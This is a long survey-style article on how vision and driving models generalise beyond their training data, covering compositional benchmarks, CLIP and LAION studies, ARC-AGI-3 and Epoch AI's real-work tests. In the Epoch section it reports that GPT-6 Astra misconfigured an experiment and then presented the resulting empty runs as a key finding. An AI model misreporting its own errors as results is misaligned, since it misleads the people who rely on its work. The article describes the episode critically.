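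Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested the methods on real images. The images came from an optical device that Gamella and others had introduced earlier, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters. Five settings determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could predict all five settings from the images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

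None of the three causal methods that Gamella and colleagues tried recovered the settings consistently. One received 60,000 images, including sets in which a single setting had shifted. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, it scored 0.891 on simulated images of the tunnel but 0.285 on real ones. They attribute the lower score to the method's sensitivity to noise, which the simulation left out. Another method failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs measured one angle almost perfectly. Most of the methods failed on the simulated images too. Failure on a system as simple as the tunnel is a bad sign, although success there would not have proved that a method works on a street.

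### What a model would have to contain

On this theory, a model that generalises widely must represent the variables that affect the outcome of its decisions, how each depends on its direct causes, and how a change in one spreads to the others. ALVINN, for example, would have to represent the position and curve of the lane, and the fact that replacing grass with concrete does not change the correct steering. It would not need to represent every detail of the image, since the reconstruction by Richens and Everitt covers only variables that influence the utility. It also would not need to represent what would have happened in a particular past case if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions does not generally determine this.

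The theory leaves open how to acquire such a model from images. People can supply part of it. When Pomerleau pasted patches onto ALVINN's training images, he was in effect intervening on the roadside while holding the steering fixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise describe augmentation as a way to remove features, which helps if the alterations happen to cancel the cues that vary between environments.

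Giving a model the causal structure may not be enough on its own. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that predict the effects of actions, some given a correct causal diagram and some not. The diagram did not directly affect out-of-distribution errors when the models could observe everything, but it helped when part of the scene was hidden. Learning causal variables from raw sensor readings with few interventions proved "practically intractable".

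Networks may also acquire parts of a causal model on their own. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. But a list of moves already specifies the relevant squares, unlike a camera image. For models that learn from images, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that mild visual changes sharply reduced how often most models' plans succeeded. A model's error in predicting what would happen next did not reliably indicate whether its plan would succeed.

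## Experiments that hold back combinations of known factors

A driving model that represented the lane, the weather and the roadside separately could in principle handle any combination of them, including ones absent from its training data. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and they test it by training a network on some combinations of known factors and evaluating it on the rest. Each part of a test image appears in the training data, but the image is outside the support of the training distribution P because the parts never appear there together.

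A set of c factors with v values each has v^c possible combinations. Ten factors with four values each have 4^10, or about a million, combinations, but four images are enough to show every value once. A training set can therefore contain every value of every factor and still miss nearly every combination.

Very large datasets also lack some combinations of known factors. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Most cells of the table were empty. Some of the missing combinations hardly exist in reality, but plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were also rare or absent.

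### Two factors on a grid

Uselis and colleagues then controlled which combinations appeared in the training set. They labelled two properties of each image, such as a digit and its colour, each with n possible values. Each value appeared in k pairs during training, and they tested the network on the remaining n(n − k) pairs. With n = 10 and k = 2, for example, the network trains on 20 pairs and is tested on 80 new ones. Other properties, such as position or background, varied freely.

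The images included coloured handwritten digits, hearts of different sizes and orientations, rendered solids, abstract outlines, and rendered animals against various backgrounds. The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to predict both values. They kept the checkpoint (saved version of the network) that did best on the test pairs. This makes the accuracies optimistic, so the failures are more convincing.

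With n = 3 and k = 2, networks were almost perfect on the pairs they had seen, but on new pairs their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percentage points to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This could be because each colour occurs with only two of the three digits in training, so it counts as evidence against the third, and every test image combines a colour with exactly that digit. Colour is a shortcut here, as it was in the tests of invariant risk minimisation. Accuracy fell much less for some other factors, by 17 points for the hue of the solids and by 3 for the orientation of the outlines.

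Accuracy on new pairs improved with greater variety in training. On coloured digits with n = 10 and 60,000 training images, it rose from 66.0% at k = 4 to 95.1% at k = 8. The abstract outlines were harder, and the network reached only 80.1% on them after training on 13 of the 14 possible partners for each value. Raising n while keeping k the same also improved accuracy, even though the network then saw a smaller share of all the pairs.

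More images of the same pairs did not have this effect. With n = 3 and k = 1, the team quadrupled the number of images, and accuracy on new pairs remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on old ones. But this test was bound to fail, because at k = 1 every digit has its own colour, so the data doesn't show whether the digit label refers to the digit or the colour. The test on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects, is better evidence because it used k = 2. Extra images again made no difference, while raising n or k did.

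### Adding a vector for "red" to one for "square"

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, or vector. Its representation is linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per value:

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square).

A classifier can then work out combinations it has never seen. For example,

u(red circle) = u(red square) − u(blue square) + u(blue circle).

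Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, and k = 2. Colour 1 appears with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on, until colour 100 appears with shapes 100 and 1. Writing (i, j) for the vector of colour i with shape j, the unseen pair (1, 4) is

(1, 4) = (1, 2) − (2, 2) + (2, 3) − (3, 3) + (3, 4).

Similar chains reach every other pair, so 200 seen combinations cover all 10,000. Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can then correctly identify both values in all 9,800 unseen pairs. Their proof also requires the 200 value vectors to span 199 dimensions, which prevents one value from looking like a mixture of others.

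The share of combinations needed shrinks as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with ten values each make 10^10 combinations, but if each combination's vector is the sum of the vectors for its values, 91 well-chosen combinations determine all the rest. The chosen combinations must be linked by shared values, though. If the first 50 colours appeared only with the first 50 shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, nothing would link the two groups, and the observed combinations would not determine the vector for a colour from one group paired with a shape from the other.

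The theorem assumes this structure but does not explain how a network would acquire it. Among the networks Uselis and colleagues trained, those that had seen fewer than 10% of the pairs could not reliably tell the values apart. Those that had seen 25% to 75% could, but reached only 60% to 80% accuracy on new pairs. Above 75%, sums of value vectors accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the features, and accuracy on new pairs exceeded 90% on most datasets. A network trained from scratch therefore had to see most of the pairs before it developed the structure that makes two pairs per value enough. The theorem helps only when the features already have this structure, which pretraining might supply.

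### How far pretrained features add up

Uselis and colleagues tested this on DINO, a family of models that learn from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They left the models unchanged, computed the value vectors from two combinations per value, and used these to classify new combinations. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but no model did well on everything.

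Pretraining reduced but did not remove the need for varied combinations. The team also trained small classifiers on the pretrained features of the abstract outlines. When these classifiers were trained on 25% of the pairs, accuracy on the rest was 70% for a large DINO model and 64% for CLIP. When they were trained on 93% of the pairs, accuracy was 95% for DINO and 84% for CLIP.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured how much of the variation in a model's features could be explained by sums of value vectors. In the part of the features that their classifiers used, these sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a network with random weights. Models with a higher share were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The paper proves that, for factors with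 two values, this additive structure is both necessary and sufficient for a classifier to generalise from every permitted training set and give the same probabilities whichever set it is trained on. This is a demanding definition of success, and a system could be useful without meeting it.

Being able to read a factor off a model's features with a simple classifier is much weaker evidence. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed in a simulation that such a classifier was as accurate on a random network with about 100 hidden units as on a trained one. Under stricter tests, the features of six pretrained vision models had more structure than random features, but much less than they would have if the factors accounted for most of the variation.

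Even with the right features, a model may not generalise well to new combinations. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) included a model that received an ideal representation of each scene. It was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when it trained on fewer combinations.

### Diffusion models inside and outside the training range

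Generating an image is harder in one respect than classifying it, because a generator has to get every requested property right. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on simple 64 by 64 pixel pictures. The models received the desired size, position, rotation, count, shape or colour as input, and a program checked whether the generated picture matched the request.

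For one test, the team used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. They kept the number of images at about 15,000 and varied how many of the combinations the images covered.

| Combinations in training | Images per combination | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 1,900 | 38% |
| 16 | about 940 | 90% |
| 24 | about 625 | 100% |

The first figure is an average over three runs that differed widely. With more shapes or colours, accuracy was still about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% in every setting with at least six. This fits the earlier result that raising n helps at a fixed k, and suggests that how many other values each value is paired with may matter more than the share of all pairs. But accuracy on combinations of shape and count stayed poor even with most combinations in training, largely because the models drew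 objects that touched and merged.

Sethi and colleagues also asked for values beyond the training range of a single factor, which no new combination of old values can supply.

| Factor | Training range | Values tested outside it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | About 5 or 6 pixels farther out | 29.7% |
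| Rotation | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 52.5% |

By comparison, accuracy on unseen values between the training values was 97% to 100% for size, position and rotation. Circles were usually correct up to a radius of 24 pixels, and all three models failed from 27 pixels upward. The average for rotation combines very different results from ten models that differed only in their random seed. Four had an average error below 2° across all the new angles, while three had average errors above 40°.

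Training on 80,000 images instead of 10,000, with about the same number of training steps, did not extend the range for any factor. A network about 14 times larger did better on average for count and position, but not for size or rotation. The form of the input mattered more in some cases. The model reached the 51.5% in the table with a simple linear encoding of the radius, but only 7.1% with a sine-wave encoding. Pushkin and colleagues found a similar dependence on encoding in much simpler models.

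An unfamiliar value of one factor could also reduce accuracy on others. In models that controlled position and size, accuracy on familiar sizes fell from almost 100% to 8.9% when the requested position was out of range. In a model with four factors, an out-of-range position reduced accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, but colour stayed at 100%. An out-of-range size caused no similar drop in the other factors. Factors that a model controls independently in familiar conditions may therefore interfere with one another in unfamiliar ones.

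Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained image generators. None followed a requested size better than chance, although the best model placed objects correctly 89% of the time. The training data of such models are mostly unknown, so this test cannot distinguish unfamiliar requests from familiar ones that the models handle badly.

### A case in which scaling worked

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each task was a mathematical function built by adding a few weight matrices, or modules, from a fixed set. An ordinary network received an input and a description of the modules, and had to predict the function's output. With 16 modules in the set and up to three per task, its predictions accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the outputs on tasks it had never seen. This held for six ways of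 describing the task, including an instruction in words and a set of worked examples.

Larger networks generalised better, even though they had more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising the tasks one by one would take exponentially many. The proof does not show that training will find the general solution.

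Their result is compatible with that of Uselis and colleagues, because scaling the data here meant adding different tasks rather than more examples of the same ones. The training tasks also had to link the modules, so that no group of modules appeared only with its own members, and performance dropped when some modules were rare. The experiment shows that a network can generalise in this way without a special architecture, but each task came with a complete description of its modules, which a camera image lacks.

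*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studied models that carry out sequences of operations and concluded that many positive results for models that answer directly, without intermediate steps, "may be artifacts of benchmark design".

### More factors, and factors nobody listed

These experiments can show that a greater variety of combinations causes higher accuracy, because the researchers change the set of combinations while keeping the network and the number of images fixed. However, most of the experiments vary only two factors at a time and use synthetic images, so the percentages do not carry over to street scenes with dozens of factors.

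An experiment with a simulated robot gives some idea of how the need for data grows with a third factor. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the robot put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. Each instruction contains three pairs of values, such as a particular object with a particular button. There are 48 such pairs in total, so 16 well-chosen instructions can cover every pair once. After training on such a set, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 instructions, compared with 78.6% overall for a robot trained on all 64.

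If covering pairs is enough, the exponential growth in combinations is much less of a problem. With ten factors of four values each, about 102 randomly chosen combinations bring the expected number of missing pairs below one. With 100 factors, about 175 of the more than 10^60 possible combinations are enough. Wang and colleagues caution that longer tasks may require coverage of larger groups of factors. They also found that when there were few demonstrations in total, training on the 16 instructions beat training on all 64, which left too few demonstrations of each.

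Covering pairs also requires a list of the factors. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, collected data for real robots by varying properties of the object, the action and the surroundings. They report gains of more than 45% with a fifth to a tenth of the demonstrations, but note that the factors behind real tasks are difficult to define explicitly. Factors can also interact, so that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Headlights glare off a road only when it is both dark and wet, so images of night and images of rain do not show what a rainy night looks like. Researchers can only vary the factors they have thought of. Pomerleau, for example, began altering the roadside in ALVINN's training images after the vehicle had swerved at the bridge.

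## What large-scale training changes

Researchers would not have to list the factors of variation if the training set were broad enough to contain them. For example, researchers who gather hundreds of millions of images from the web do not have to think of including concrete barriers or wet roads at night, because other people have already photographed them.

A short calculation shows how much a broader training set can help. Suppose that images of one kind make up a share α of the training distribution, and that a test consists entirely of such images. Their density ratio is then 1/α. Mistakes on them also count towards the average error under P, so

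R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f)/α.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions (drawings, paintings and similar depictions) make up about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images and about 14% of LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned images from the web. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs from P could therefore be wrong on up to about 85% of renditions if P is ImageNet, but on at most about 7% if P is LAION-200M. If P contains no renditions, the formula gives no limit. Far fewer images are unfamiliar to a network trained on web data, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it to cope better with the ones that are.

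### Accuracy before and after a shift

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built several test sets that share ImageNet's classes but differ in where the pictures come from or how they look.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs, meant to resemble the original test set |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions, seen from unusual angles |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because they are hard for a standard network trained on ImageNet |
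| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions |

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many networks on pairs of test sets like these and found that accuracy after a shift was close to a linear function of accuracy before it. Tripuraneni and colleagues derived this pattern exactly for a much simpler model. Networks that did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs also did better on the shifted images, but networks trained only on ImageNet rarely rose far above the line. Researchers call a network's height above the line its effective robustness.

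CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions using 400 million captioned images from the web, was well above the line. It classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits best as a caption, so it does not need ImageNet's training images. When Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they compared it with an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-Sketch CLIP scored 60.2% and the other network scored 25.2%.

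CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, including its use of captions, its training objective and the amount of data. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these factors separately in 2022 and found that the difference in effective robustness came from which images the training data contained. The other factors had little effect. Networks trained on the same data had similar effective robustness, whether they learned from captions or class labels and whatever their architecture. Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the images was responsible.

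### Deleting the closest images

One possibility was that the web data contained the test images or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with a close match, classifying up to 69% correctly when the web data contained a duplicate and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

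To test whether the close matches caused the high scores, the team found each test image's nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that neighbour was. This left the test images no closer to the web data than to ImageNet. CLIP models trained from scratch on the remaining images lost some accuracy on some benchmarks, but their overall performance stayed high.

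Training images similar to the test set do matter in large numbers. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the 50 to 150 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted the same number at random. Deleting the least similar images had almost no effect until only about 100 million were left. A selection of 100 million images that resembled six common test sets was roughly as good for training as the full 200 million. Relevance therefore explains more of CLIP's success on these tests than size, which explains little by itself.

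### Deleting every drawing

This pruning removed the closest match to each sketch but left many other sketches. At least 6.4% of the images in one of the pruned datasets were still renditions. A model could learn from them how drawings differ from photographs, learn from photographs what a particular animal looks like, and combine the two. Like the experiments with coloured digits, this tests a new combination of familiar factors, which is easier than recognising drawings without having seen any in training.

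The 2024 study set up this harder test by removing the whole domain. The team hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine surface texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and collages and pictures of text as ambiguous. The team then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the full collection.

The team set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images they accepted were of the right kind, which meant discarding more than half of the natural images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The usual test sets also needed cleaning, because in several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain.

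The team trained the same small version of CLIP from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each. These are its average accuracies on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
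| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with the random sample, which also contained many ambiguous pictures. Without renditions in the training data, CLIP's effective robustness on them fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. Some ability still carried over, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes.

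Adding more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of between 4 and 57 million images. At every size, a model trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample, for most of the rendition test sets. They expect the same at larger scales, but they are extrapolating from small models and training sets that span little more than one order of magnitude. The true loss of accuracy may also be larger than they measured, because their filter let some non-natural images through. If 2% of LAION-Natural is not natural, the "photographs only" model saw about a million such images.

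The mixing experiments are more encouraging about scale. With the total number of images fixed, mixtures with large shares of both photographs and renditions gave the best overall accuracy. The paper gives two different ranges for the best ratio, and equal shares fall within both. When the team added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Models evidently learn much of what they need for drawings from photographs, but they can't use most of it until they have trained on some drawings.

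### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is fair as a judgement on the benchmarks. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is evidence of OOD generalisation only if the training data contained no sketches, and CLIP's training data contained millions of renditions.

The word is misleading for someone who needs a program that recognises drawings, because CLIP does recognise them, and the drawings it learned from will remain on the web. Developers who find a gap can also use the mixing result, since a broadly trained model needs relatively few examples of a new domain.

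Broad training data still leaves out domains for which nobody has examples yet. Web data includes sketches because people have drawn them for centuries, but it has no images from a medical scanner that goes on sale next year. Familiar domains also have gaps. For example, Uselis and colleagues found that some plausible adjective-noun pairs were missing from LAION-400M. Whether broad data is enough therefore depends on how often a model will be given inputs of a kind that nobody recorded in advance, which its accuracy on sketches does not measure.

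Pretrained vision models still showed this dependence in the combination experiments of 2025 and 2026. But none of those experiments repeated the LAION-Natural design with a current model, which would require retraining the model with a whole domain removed from its training data.

### Games without instructions

The web cannot contain the rules of an unpublished game. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet devised to test AI systems on puzzles they have not seen before. The first two generations consist of static visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must try actions to learn what they do, discover what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

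ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation set its human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes relative to this baseline, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

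*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% by the summer, and the autumn's models scored much higher.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
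| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The score for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted elsewhere. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the score of 100%.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result does not fit Sutskever's 2025 remark that models generalise dramatically worse than people. The action count leaves out what Astra learned in pretraining, but also what the human players had learned in their lives.

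In its notes during the games, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, using its own compact shorthand. In one game it wrote down the lengths of several moving parts, matched each control to its coordinates, and listed the order in which to extend and retract them. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

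These notes roughly fit the theorem of Richens and Everitt that an agent able to cope with many changes has learned how actions lead to outcomes. But the games leave out the hardest part of learning causes from images. The model receives each frame as text, the objects are simple, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of a street seen through a camera.

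### What learning during the test contributes

The weights of these models do not change during play, so everything a model learns about a game is in its context, the text available to it at each step. The two setups differ in how much of that text a model can keep. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

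This had a larger effect than letting the model think for longer.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited in the same way. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could retain its reasoning and condense the conversation. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thought it might be unfair for companies to use different settings, but found it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

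The adapted setup gives a model no extra information about a game, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% measures what it can work out. Its standard score is lower mostly because it has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with only its own notes.

ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the problem ALVINN faced because the player can learn during the test. Zhao proves that no amount of training data settles how to handle bridges, but the proof is about a learner that receives only training data. A player of ARC-AGI-3 receives new data from Q after every action and can choose actions that provide the information it needs. A mistake adds a few extra moves. ALVINN could not learn as it drove, and the safety driver took over after its first mistake on the bridge.

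Smaller systems can also learn this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 competition that runs an openly available language model offline on a single graphics card. The agent uses short bursts of actions to test guesses about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can read later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

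### How long a benchmark stays new

ARC Prize publishes some of the games and withholds others. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are for "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to a company's servers when it tests the company's model. Developers can't train on the exact rules of the withheld games unless something leaks.

Competition entries run without internet access, which gives some protection against leaks. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that the best entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 reached 91.25%. According to ARC Prize's account of the 2025 results, the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier scored 24%, and the best commercial model 37.6%. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the progress.

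The test games are secret, but since March every developer has known how ARC Prize scores them and that they are turn-based with hidden rules. OpenAI used the public games to find out which settings help. Frieder trained some of the system's weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, but did not train them on the test games. A model tested in November may have had much more practice with games of this type than one tested in March. Outsiders can't tell how much, since the leading companies do not disclose their full training data.

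So the same score has two possible explanations. The model may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, or its training may now cover this family of games so well that a new game only combines known mechanics in a new way. Both abilities are useful, but only the first would carry over to a very different kind of task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive and said the key open question was how robust its world models are.

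On ARC-AGI-3, current models can master some games they have never seen, with fewer actions than most people need, when they can experiment freely and see the results. This rules out one version of the claim that OOD generalisation is unsolved. ARC Prize notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent how open-ended the real world is.

### Ordinary work with a demanding standard

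Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, rather than on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. It graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models fully met the standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble recognising which findings were important.

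Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is less useful than it sounds, because a person still has to find and correct every mistake. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

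The same GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier. One likely reason for the contrast is that a game shows a player at once whether an action worked, while nothing on the screen shows that a chart is too crowded or that a surprising result comes from a faulty setup. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

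These are much less clearly failures of OOD generalisation. Charts and research plans are common on the web, and Epoch did not compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. The models may have fallen short because the tasks are hard, because they checked their work poorly, or because Epoch's standards differ from those in their training data. Only the last is a distribution shift. The result shows that models are not yet reliable enough to take over this work, but they could be unreliable for reasons other than poor OOD generalisation.

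That limit is not fixed either. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a separate test with real freelance projects. The share that AI agents completed at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% by July 2026.

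Epoch's November results also suggest that benchmark scores and performance on this kind of work don't follow anything like the ImageNet line. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, but their scores on Epoch's own tasks differed by 17 points. Two models and a small set of tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who chose between these models by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference.

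## Driving systems tested under controlled shifts

Weather, traffic and scenery change together on a real road, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure like ALVINN's at the bridge. A simulator lets researchers send a driving system down the same street twice and change only one condition.

Most of the systems in these tests work much as ALVINN did. A network turns camera images, sometimes combined with distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR), into internal features. It uses these features to predict either steering, throttle and braking directly, or the points the car should pass through over the next few seconds. If it predicts points, a simpler controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The network usually learns by imitating a human driver or a rule-based program.

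The easiest way to test a driving network is to compare its plans with what a recorded driver did. In this open-loop test, every frame comes from the recorded drive, so errors can't build up. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, so if the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next frame shows the road from there. If the training data contain no such views, the network's next decision may be worse. Small error rates also matter more in closed-loop tests. A system that makes an unrecoverable mistake on one frame in 1,000 completes 200 frames without one only 82% of the time.

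### One, two or three changes at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that starts from recordings of real drives and redraws the camera's view as the simulated car moves. They described each environment by five factors, which give 96 combinations: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The main training set was 14 recordings from the countryside on dry summer days with cars. The tests changed one, two or three factors, and an attempt succeeded if the car got through 200 frames, or 6.7 seconds, without a collision or other serious error.

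Moving from countryside to city and moving from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average, and were among the most harmful single changes. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and moderate rain reduced it by 7%.

Pretrained features made an even larger difference than the choice of network, which itself mattered a lot. Mallak and Maalouf compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters across the whole image) and a Transformer. They also trained Transformers on frozen features from DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 (which connects images to a language model).

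| Network | Mean success under shift | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 36.9% | – |
| Convolutional | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The plain Transformer's success rate fell from 100% in familiar conditions to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. With BLIP-2 features, the success rate was 89%, 88% and 90% after one, two and three changes. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 33 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes to reach one decision, so this version could not drive a real car. DINO's success rate is less than five percentage points lower than BLIP-2's, and it is almost 60 times faster, though still slightly too slow to process every frame at 30 frames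 a second.

Even the best success rate, 88.5% of 6.7-second attempts, is low for driving. If failures came at a constant rate, a system that performed this well would have about a one in three chance of driving for a minute without failing.

### Combinations that do not add up

Moving from a country road by day to a city at night would reduce success by about 62% if the effects of the two changes simply added up, but the average reduction was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. The network with BLIP-2 features succeeded on 60.6% of attempts in the city by day, 80.7% in the city in rain and 84.8% in the city at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may bring out useful edges. The night recordings may also happen to show easier roads, since VISTA depends on which real drives are available.

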